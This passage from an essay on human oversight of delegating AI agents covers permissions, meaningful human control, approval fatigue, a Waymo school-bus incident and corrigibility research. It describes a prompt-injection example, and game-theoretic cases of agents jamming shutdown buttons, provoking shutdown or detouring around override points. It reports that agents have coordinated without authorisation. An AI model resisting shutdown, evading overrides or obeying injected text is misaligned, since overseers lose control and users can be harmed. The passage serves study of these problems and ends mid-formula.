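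Shared errors can make a single chain of agents more reliable. If every agent is a copy of one model, and all the copies misread the same 2 percent of instructions, then the other agents will correctly read any instruction that the first one does. An instruction gets through twenty links correctly with probability 0.98, compared with 0.67 if their errors were independent. But every warehouse that sends a given misread instruction gets the same wrong result. Tomašev and colleagues argue that, on a larger scale, dependence on a few underlying models creates a single point of failure and could lead to cascading failures.

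Sending the manager's original words along with every instruction may be a cheaper remedy than using a second model. The refrigeration agent could then have compared its plan with the original request instead of relying on a retold version. This wouldn't help if the request left something out, and it might give some agents information they shouldn't have.

### Permissions and the confused deputy

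Limits on permissions matter most when the instruction is already wrong. The orchestrator can change the temperature in all six rooms, but the refrigeration agent needs access only to room 2 and only until Thursday noon. If it had inherited the orchestrator's full access, one bad plan could have thawed the whole warehouse. Tomašev and colleagues call the narrowing of authority at each step privilege attenuation. A delegating agent should pass on only the access that the smaller task needs, so that an attacker who takes over one agent at the edge of the network doesn't gain control of all of it.

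Permissions can be narrowed by operation as well as by place. An agent might be able to read certain rows of a database but not change them, or lower a freezer's temperature but not raise it, which would have saved the ice cream. In hospitals and critical infrastructure, access to sensitive systems should last only as long as the task. The framework also calls for automatically revoking an agent's permissions, throughout the chain below it, if it starts behaving suspiciously.

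Even an agent with carefully limited permissions can use them for the wrong party. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. In his example, a company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file, even though the user didn't.

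The compiler acted for the user with authority it had from the company, and didn't distinguish between the two. AI agents are especially prone to this because their instructions and the material they work on both arrive as text. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document describing how its models should behave, gives an example. A user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary, but the article's last line asks the model to search the user's email and send any matches to a stranger. The model can read and send the user's email, which the stranger can't do. Under the Model Spec, the model should write the summary and ask the user about the last line before acting on it.

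Attenuation limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it doesn't stop the deputy from misusing the authority it still has. A forged message from the fish supplier could still cause the refrigeration agent to warm room 2. In Hardy's case, the solution was to require whoever makes a request to also supply the authority for it. The compiler would then have tried to write to the billing file with the user's permissions, and failed.

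### What developers tell their models

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks the instructions a model may receive. Its own fixed rules, called root rules, come first, followed by system-level rules that the company can vary between products. Developers' instructions come next, then users', then default guidelines. The output of a tool, such as a web search, has no authority by itself. However, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a model may treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

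Under this ranking, a sub-agent's report that comes back to an orchestrator as tool output would generally count as information, not a command. Passing text down the chain is riskier. An orchestrator might copy a sentence from a supplier's email into its instructions to a sub-agent. The sentence had no authority in the email, but the sub-agent may receive it as an instruction from its user unless the orchestrator marks it as a quotation.

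The 2025 edition also regulates delegation. It lists creating sub-agents as a high-risk activity, alongside hacking and self-modification, and prohibits a model from creating them unless its instructions explicitly authorise it. A model must work within an agreed scope that covers its subgoals, its costs and when it must ask for approval. Every scope needs a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. A model that delegates must make sure that all its sub-agents, and their sub-agents, work under the same scope and obey later changes, including requests to stop work.

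"The same scope" is weaker than the DeepMind rule that authority should shrink. It stops a sub-agent from doing what the orchestrator couldn't, but it would let the refrigeration agent control all six rooms. It is also ambiguous about whether sub-agents share a budget. If ten sub-agents each work under the manager's £500 limit, they could spend £5,000 between them. OpenAI presumably intends a shared total, and the document elsewhere favors minimal access, but an orchestrator would have to work that out.

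OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new edition updates the chain of command and adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. The blogger thezvi compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. One exception was the section on controlling side effects, which in the 2025 edition counted delegating to a sub-agent as a side effect. OpenAI moved this section from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, where they can explicitly override it. According to an AI model that thezvi consulted, the move made no practical difference, given what users could already do, but thezvi still regretted it.

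He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. In a chain of agents, an auditor can use the logs to check whether a sub-agent stayed within its scope much more easily than whether it has good character. But rules about scope don't cover details like the ice cream, and an agent with good judgment might have asked what was in the room.

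Neither kind of document physically prevents anything. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec. Agents have also coordinated in ways that nobody authorised. An instruction to respect a limit therefore works best when permissions outside the model also enforce that limit.

### When the chain leaves the organisation

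The warehouse can impose such permissions on its own agents but not on the supplier's agent, which negotiates the delivery time and may belong to a company that doesn't know the warehouse's rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Australia's industry department funded, sorts deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share.

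- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them, as in an insurer's internal claims pipeline.
- Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. None of them can control the whole system alone, and their incentives may conflict.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and some failures appear only across whole populations of agents.

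Their main conclusion is that the available controls, and who can use them, depend on which of these situations an organisation is in. This raises a problem for one of the DeepMind proposals. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a central registry of agents could scale, and prefer decentralised markets in which agents bid for tasks. The warehouse might well find a cheaper or better refrigeration agent through such a market. But using that agent would move the cooling from a system the warehouse can stop by itself to one where stopping depends on other companies' cooperation or on the terms of a contract.

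An organisation that enters an open environment still controls what its own agents may do there. Reid and colleagues examine two settings for open environments, one of which is to lock down an agent's operating scope. The warehouse could let an agent read the supplier's messages and update the delivery calendar, but not change freezer settings. A forged message might then produce a wrong delivery time, and the fish might arrive to a room that isn't ready, but the message couldn't switch off the compressors through that agent.

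## When does a human supervisor actually hold control?

Limits on permissions reduce the harm an agent can do, but someone still has to notice when it goes wrong within those limits. The warehouse manager had full authority over the freezers on Wednesday afternoon but still lost the ice cream because nobody told them the room was warming. The manager lacked meaningful human control, the standard DiNapoli would use instead of the loop terms. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) states that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and that it still has no universally accepted definition.

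The most influential philosophical account of human control is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It deals mainly with weapons but is meant to cover self-driving cars and other machines too. The paper argues that being in the loop is not enough for control. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process, but has neither the information nor the options to change the outcome.

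### Guidance control

Philosophers who study free will had already asked what kind of control people need over their own behavior to be responsible for it. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered that people need guidance control, which has two conditions.

The first condition is that the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble on the street, know they ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house.

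The process must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and subliminal persuasion. People make a process their own by seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result.

Neither condition requires a decision to be free of ordinary causes, so the theory can be extended to machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and restate both conditions for the people and the machine together.

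### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The condition covers what the system would do if things were different, as well as what it does now. Suppose a weapon has a detector for children near a target. The detector tracks their presence only if it reports children when they are there and would report none if they weren't.

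An image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies fails this condition. It sorted new photographs correctly, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf, so its correct results were no evidence that it was responding to the animals.

Whether a system passes also depends on where people use it. A self-driving vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists fails on an ordinary street, but it could arguably pass in a lane closed to cyclists. Similarly, the refrigeration agent in the warehouse might have passed in an empty room.

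Tracking doesn't require the people's reasons to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what the commander wants, so they consider it to be under meaningful human control, and the commander is plainly to blame.

### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving. The tracing condition extends this idea to several people and machines. It requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them to account for its effects.

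A pilot with an automatic collision-avoidance system can still count as being in control. The pilot normally defers to the system in a split-second emergency, but has a duty to check beforehand, or have someone else check, that it will allow them to do what they ought to do. A pilot who skipped the check can be responsible for a collision they could no longer prevent. If the pilot did check but the designers had misunderstood their own system, the designers may be responsible.

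The condition fails if the necessary understanding is split between people. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody trained them properly. Everyone may mean well, but no one both knows the limits and feels answerable for what happens.

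I think it is reasonable to require one person to have both kinds of understanding, even though organisations divide up knowledge all the time. The programmers' knowledge can't prevent an accident unless it reaches someone who will act on it. The programmers could tell the commanders what the weapon can't do, which is fairly easy compared with redesigning it.

### Whose reasons should the machine track?

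One objection to this account is that "reasons" is ambiguous. A driver may want to turn right because she believes the road leads home. Her belief and desire are her motivating reason. If the road is closed, she has no good reason to turn, or in philosophical terms no normative reason. The ambiguity leaves open whether the car should respond to what she believes or to the facts.

The theory of guidance control seems to require that a person respond to facts that count for or against an action, not only to their own desires and beliefs. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons all the time: a desire for the drug and a belief about how to get it. We doubt that they are in control because they can't respond to the good reasons they have to stop.

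But it is hard to use tracking to show who is responsible as well. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a good reason for one person is equally a good reason for anyone else in the same position. The driver, the designer and the mayor then all have the same reason for the car not to hit a cyclist, so the car's response to that reason doesn't show which of them controls it. The simplest solution is to use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, and tracking only to judge whether the system responds to the right things.

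Counting only good reasons seems right, but then the unlawful attack no longer passes the tracking condition, although the commander controls the weapon as fully as anyone could. A machine that always did the right thing while ignoring its supervisor would also pass. Whether a machine responds to good reasons is a different question from whether a particular person can steer it, and the phrase "meaningful human control" covers both.

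### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a chapter on military robots, argues that meaningful human control is the wrong requirement. It defines such control as an operator directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene in what it does. The chapter argues that it is paradoxical to buy a machine for its autonomy and then restrict it this way, and that an enemy can cut off the operator's control by jamming the radio.

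Their alternative borrows from mission command, which NATO and many Western armies profess to follow. A commander states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to carry it out. A machine given such an order could also divide the mission and pass parts to other machines, as an orchestrator does.

They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the robot to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 percent to the journey. Dust on the track slows it down, which adds 2 to 3 percent, so it carries on and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only workable detour adds 7 percent. The robot tries to report this, but it is in a radio dead zone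 and the message fails. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander learns of this partway through and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working properly. The detour was probably the right decision, and a good human driver might well have made it. But the approval didn't give the commander control over the choice, because the robot had already made it and would have done the same if the commander had objected. The commander had indirect control through the original order, which didn't say what to do if the radio failed. Whether the robot stayed within the commander's control therefore depends on whether the commander knew it would treat the 5 percent limit as flexible when out of contact.

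An earlier version of the idea handles this better. Hepworth and colleagues note that a 2023 paper by Devitt introduced "meaningful human command" with a proposal modelled on the instructions patients leave in case they can no longer decide for themselves. The commander would decide in advance what the machine may do in a range of situations. An order allowing detours of up to 10 percent during radio silence would have covered the fallen tree, and the commander would have kept control through the dead zone.

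I'm not sure command differs from control as much as the chapter suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow a person to be in control at a distance, without approving each act, so a well-designed command could satisfy their account. The sharper disagreement is about responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues hold that a chain of human responsibility always exists because people always decide to deploy the machine. But the case of the programmers and the commanders suggests that a chain of decisions isn't enough if nobody in it understood what they were deciding.

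Mission command also relies on qualities that machines may lack. In the chapter's comparison of military principles, which draws on earlier work, mutual trust does not apply to machines, and shared understanding, intent, orders and disciplined initiative apply only partly.

### What a supervisor needs

To control a system in practice, a supervisor needs information about what it is doing, time to act, enough skill to judge it, the authority to intervene and an override that works. If any of these is missing, the others may be useless. The warehouse manager and the robot's commander both had authority, but the manager lacked information and the commander lacked a working radio.

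What a supervisor needs depends on when they step in. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) consider how an agent's work can drift from its user's goal and end in altered data or deleted files. They distinguish three oversight practices: auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering. An auditor has more time, but can't recover a file the agent has deleted unless there is a backup. Someone who monitors or steers the agent might save the file, but has to keep up with the agent.

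### Ironies of automation

Supervisors also need skill, which is easy to overlook because they usually have it when they start. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how they lose it in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her point that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared to step in when it matters most.

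After automation, a plant operator who used to run a process by hand every day might take over only twice a year, when something has gone wrong that the designers didn't foresee. The operator then handles only the hardest cases, with almost no practice on the easy ones. A more reliable machine makes this worse because it gives the operator even less practice. Airlines partly remedy this by training pilots in how each mode of the automation can fail and encouraging them to fly by hand now and then.

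A different problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Practice alone doesn't cure it. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a *Financial Times* column in *The Straits Times*, mentions drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. It also describes a test-track experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

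In the Volvo test, a person in the driving seat could see the object and brake without any special expertise, so the participants who hit it probably didn't lack skill or authority. It seems more likely that they expected the car to deal with the object until it was too late. Most participants did avoid it, which shows that a human backup is unreliable but not useless. The rate comes from one test track and may not carry over to ordinary roads or to other kinds of machine.

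### Approving what agents do

Software agents offer much more data on supervision, because many ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, originally asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

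Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This alone doesn't show that they are careless, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that people judge a whole plan more critically than one command out of hundreds.

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. In auto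 mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action instead of a person. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

This result calls for caution because Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, where a mistake would have had consequences for them. I expect people would do better than 13.6 percent with their own files at stake, though it is hard to say how much better. The decline over a session is probably the more useful finding, because it fits what Bainbridge and others would have predicted.

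The person would also add little to the classifier. Human testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so if both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 943 between them, or 89.6 percent instead of 89. The two checks weren't independent. People caught about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the classifier to catch apparently tended to be hard for people too.

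Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or work.

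Users were moving away from approving each action even before the default changed. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text.

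People disagree about what this means. Anthropic sees a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, and Resilient Cyber agrees. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rise from 5 to 9 percent fits both descriptions. But we can't tell from the interruption rate whether these users are in control, because it doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. For example, it would include a user who stopped the agent to correct its formatting but missed a deleted database.

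Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while also judging each request for permission, following a plan with many steps and guessing at side effects, all from records that appear faster than anyone can read them. So people take shortcuts, and experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, or that an agent will do what its plan describes. This second shortcut makes it less reassuring that users reject 39 percent of plans, because an agent can depart from a plan even after its user has examined it carefully.

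Careless approvals from tired users may also create a feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback, and if it includes these approvals, the next model may learn that bad actions are acceptable.

The evidence behind the position paper is uneven. Studies of agents directly support its claim about approval fatigue. Its claim that supervising agents erodes people's skills relies more on people's own reports and on research into other uses of automation and AI, such as essay writing. That claim is plausible, but nobody seems to have followed a group of supervisors for years and measured whether their skills declined.

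Proposed remedies include deliberate pauses at important points, rotating supervisors before their attention fails, and regular practice without the agent. Kopalnia Wiedzy, a Polish science site, highlights the most demanding one, which is for users to state their reasons before they approve something, except on trivial matters. This would make it harder to approve by reflex, but it would also take time, and supervisors of fast agents have little of it.

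### Reading one action in five

Suppose a group of agents takes 600 actions an hour, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to understand each one. She can read 120 an hour, or 20 percent of them. If she catches 80 percent of the harmful actions she reads, and harmful actions are equally common among those she doesn't read, she catches 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent of the harmful actions. She misses the other 84 percent even though she is alert, competent and never takes a break.

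| Arrangement | Actions read | Harmful actions caught, of those read | Harmful actions caught, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert reviewer | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Five alert reviewers | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Five reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers | 100% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| One alert reviewer, with software that puts 90% of the harmful actions among the 120 she reads | 20% | 80% | 72% |

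Five inattentive reviewers who read everything catch fewer problems than one alert reviewer who reads a fifth of it. A company could therefore truthfully say that a human approves every action and still have less oversight than a company that checks only a sample.

In the last row, the software decides what the reviewer sees, so she can't catch the 10 percent of harmful actions that it leaves out. She also can't know how many there are unless someone checks a random sample of the actions she isn't shown. This arrangement still looks like the best trade-off in the table, and many organisations will probably end up with something like it.

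A reviewer can catch a harmful action too late to prevent it. If the agents wait for her approval, one reviewer slows them from 600 actions an hour to 120, which defeats much of the purpose of using them. If they don't wait, she often finds out after the fact and controls only the actions she can still reverse. Agents could reasonably proceed with reversible actions and wait before irreversible ones, though this is easier to arrange for edits to a document than for a car in traffic.

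### A school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport safety investigator.

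Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a message to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth car had passed, the worker answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, the car behind followed, and nobody crashed.

By Waymo's classification, the car was driving throughout, and the worker only answered a question. Waymo classes the system as Level 4 on the car industry's scale of automation, which means the car does all the driving within a limited area and doesn't need a person to take over. The NTSB report defines remote assistance as information or advice.

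The answer still seems to have decided what happened. The car had stopped correctly without help, and it would presumably have stayed there if the worker had said yes. In McCarthy's sense of "can", the worker could make the car wait or go, at least for those few seconds. But the worker controlled only that one decision, was in another state, and knew the street only through what the system supplied. The NTSB hadn't determined the probable cause when it published the report, so it is unclear whether the worker had a poor view, was in a hurry or made a mistake.

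The car and the worker together failed the tracking condition. The people who wrote the traffic law and those who built the car wanted it to stop for children, but it left because it relied on a false answer about the street. Tracing points beyond the worker to people at the company. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and that Waymo recalled its vehicles in December. The recall was a software update for 3,067 vehicles. People at the company therefore knew about the weakness a month before the worker in Novi got the question. This does not settle whether the nearest operator should still be blamed.

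The update didn't end the problem. The NTSB is also investigating a pass on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more on 25 March. According to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how self-driving car companies use remote workers.

Adding a human made the outcome worse in this case, because one wrong answer from a remote worker was enough to release a car that had correctly stopped. Waymo could let one worker's answer keep a car waiting but require a second confirmation before the car passes anything that might be a school bus. Some cars would then wait longer than necessary behind a parked bus with a faulty stop arm.

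## Can a machine be designed so that it goes on accepting correction?

The driverless car in Austin stopped, asked a person and acted on the answer, which was wrong. A machine can also fail by carrying on when someone has rightly told it to stop. A switch that cuts the power can stop a simple machine. A machine that makes plans is harder to stop, because its plans might take the switch into account.

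### Serving a goal and serving a person

Suppose the refrigeration agent in the frozen-food warehouse has the single fixed goal of getting room 2 to −25 degrees by Thursday morning. If the manager switches the agent off on Wednesday, the room probably won't get there. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the manager from using the switch, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

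An agent that served the manager instead of the goal would have a reason to leave the switch alone. A manager who reaches for the switch may have remembered the ice cream, so the agent should treat this as evidence that the manager doesn't want the room at −25 after all.

### The off-switch game

Russell and three colleagues turned this idea into a small game between a robot and a human. In the game, from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot is considering an action that is worth some amount u to the human. The robot wants to do what is best for the human but doesn't know u. It has three options:

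- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields u.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields u, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Write E for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Acting yields E[u] on average. A human who knows u will allow the action if u is positive and stop it if u is negative, so deferring yields whichever is larger, u or 0. Its average is E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never smaller than u and never smaller than 0,

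E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

Deferring is therefore never worse than the robot's other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative.

For example, let u be +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting yields an expected 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot defers, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The human's veto is worth 4 points by the robot's own standard, so the robot has a reason to keep the switch working.

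This assumes that the human never makes a mistake. If the human instead chooses wrongly at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e,

which is more than 4 only while e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the toddler's choice to press it would say very little about how well the car was driving.

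### What happens when the machine is sure

The incentive to defer also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. In the table, the payoffs stay the same and only the robot's estimate of the probability that the action is good changes.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting yields | Deferring to a perfect judge yields | Deferring pays while the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
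| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 99 percent sure will defer only to someone who makes a mistake less than about once in fifty decisions, and a completely certain robot won't defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. This is arguably what we should want if the robot's confidence is justified, but a robot can be just as confident when it is wrong.

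This incentive depends on which kind of mistake the human makes. The paid testers in Anthropic's study let through 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands. Suppose a supervisor does the same and also approves every harmless action. Deferring to her yields 8 − 0.2 × 20 × 0.864, or about 4.5, which is still more than acting yields, so the robot has no reason to bypass her even though she stops few dangerous actions. If a supervisor instead blocks every bad action and 60 percent of the good ones, deferring to her yields only 3.2. That is less than acting yields, so in this game the robot has a reason to bypass her.

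Designers could try to keep the robot permanently unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes worse choices, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that in their game the human is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about u elsewhere might disable the switch first, find out more, and then decide for itself.

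### A machine that is uncertain about the wrong things

The robot's doubts also have to be the right ones. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if a programmer has made a mistake in the part of the machine that represents what people might want. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of designs to which the off-switch game belongs. The machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning what they are.)

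In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe route worth 1 point or a risky route worth 2 in good conditions and −50 in bad ones. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and only the human knows which hold. In 10 percent of machines, the programmer has typed a plus sign where there should be a minus, so the machine calculates that the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. Both numbers are greater than the safe route's 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky route whatever the human says. In 5 percent of all cases, the machine is faulty and the conditions are bad. Those cases take 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points off the average score, more than the 2 points a perfect run could earn.

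Adding a shutdown command halfway along the risky route makes no difference. The faulty machine is still uncertain and still treats the human's words as evidence, but only about whether the route is worth 2 or 54. Nothing the human says can lead it to conclude that the route is bad, because it gives that possibility zero probability.

The result changes if the programmers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown command. The human can then order the safe route and shut down any machine that disobeys, which yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Carey concludes that relying on one small module that engineers can check is safer than relying on all of the machine's beliefs being correct. But in another of his examples, the machine can detour around the only place where the shutdown command works. The faulty machine does so, and the average result is a loss again. A hard-coded command therefore works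 as an override only if the machine can't avoid the situations in which it applies.

Carey's objection seems right, and it is most serious in the cases where people need a switch. If the designers had described human preferences without errors, the machine would rarely need correcting.

### Corrigibility

Wiener doubted that a machine could be completely intelligent and completely subservient. Corrigibility asks for something less than subservience, namely that a system accept correction, modification and shutdown by its principals. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give the definition that most later work starts from. A corrigible agent

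- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about them;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

Soares and colleagues think it is better to build an agent that has no incentive to lie or to block its shutdown button than to penalise it for doing so. They think a penalised agent would still have a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

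Designing a machine to accept correction is surprisingly hard, even when the only correction is a shutdown button. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its work if nobody presses the button and some number of points for shutting down if somebody does, and the chance of a press is 50 percent. If shutting down earns 2 points, the agent expects 6, but it could jam the button, lose a point for doing so, and end up with 9. If shutting down earns 20 points, the agent expects 15, but it could get 20 by making sure someone presses the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. The two outcomes must earn the same number of points for the agent to have no reason to interfere in either direction.

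Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed utility indifference as a way to maintain that balance. When the agent shuts down, its utility score is raised to make up for whatever it would have expected to get otherwise. Soares and colleagues found that the version they analysed makes the agent shut down on command, and that the agent won't give up any of its score to change the chance that someone presses the shutdown button. But the agent also behaves exactly as if nobody were ever going to press the button, which has two bad consequences.

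The agent has no incentive to ensure that the things it builds can be shut down. If it were writing software for heavy machinery on a construction site, it wouldn't make the machines halt when someone presses the button if doing so took any effort. Likewise, people could switch off an orchestrator that starts other agents and find everything below it still running. OpenAI's rule that sub-agents must obey requests to stop addresses this by instruction but doesn't supply the missing incentive.

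The agent may also arrange its own shutdown to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The compensation for shutdown is then also 10 points, so the agent expects 10 however the coin lands, and it builds the arm.

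Even defining shutdown is difficult. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping immediately, but it would have to keep running for days to take the building down safely.

### Newer proposals and a doubt about the problem

Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their requirements, and later researchers have tried changing the agent's goals more radically. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes agents that want to be shut down, and argues that they needn't manipulate people into shutting them down.

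Another proposal is to train agents to have no preference between a long run and a short one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way to collect coins on a grid. An agent could use some of its moves to reach a button that made the game longer. Ordinary agents learned to press the button if that got them more coins. The specially trained agents chose more or less at random between a short game and a long one, but collected as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. Such an agent has little reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad, a philosopher, objects that it also performs worse, and that the loss has no upper limit, because the agent would still choose the short game about half the time however many coins the long one offered.

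Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as it is generally thought to be, at least in the most important cases, where carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked, either because it takes the request as a sign that something is wrong or because it cares about respecting people's wishes. He says the standard arguments need further assumptions to rule this out.

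This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers from a general theorem that real systems will resist shutdown. It doesn't answer Carey, though, because his faulty machine receives the request and is designed to satisfy the person, but carries on because of an error it can't detect.

### Acting or asking

Most corrections are less drastic than shutdown. The refrigeration agent could have asked before it let the room warm up. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a repeated choice. At each step the agent either acts on its own or asks, and at the same moment the person either trusts it or oversees it. If the agent asks and the person is overseeing, the person's side can replace the planned action or shut the agent down. In the other three combinations, the planned action goes ahead.

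Their main result concerns when it is safe for an agent to ask less. It applies if the interests of the two sides have a common part, Φ, such that

agent's value = Φ + A
person's value = Φ + B,

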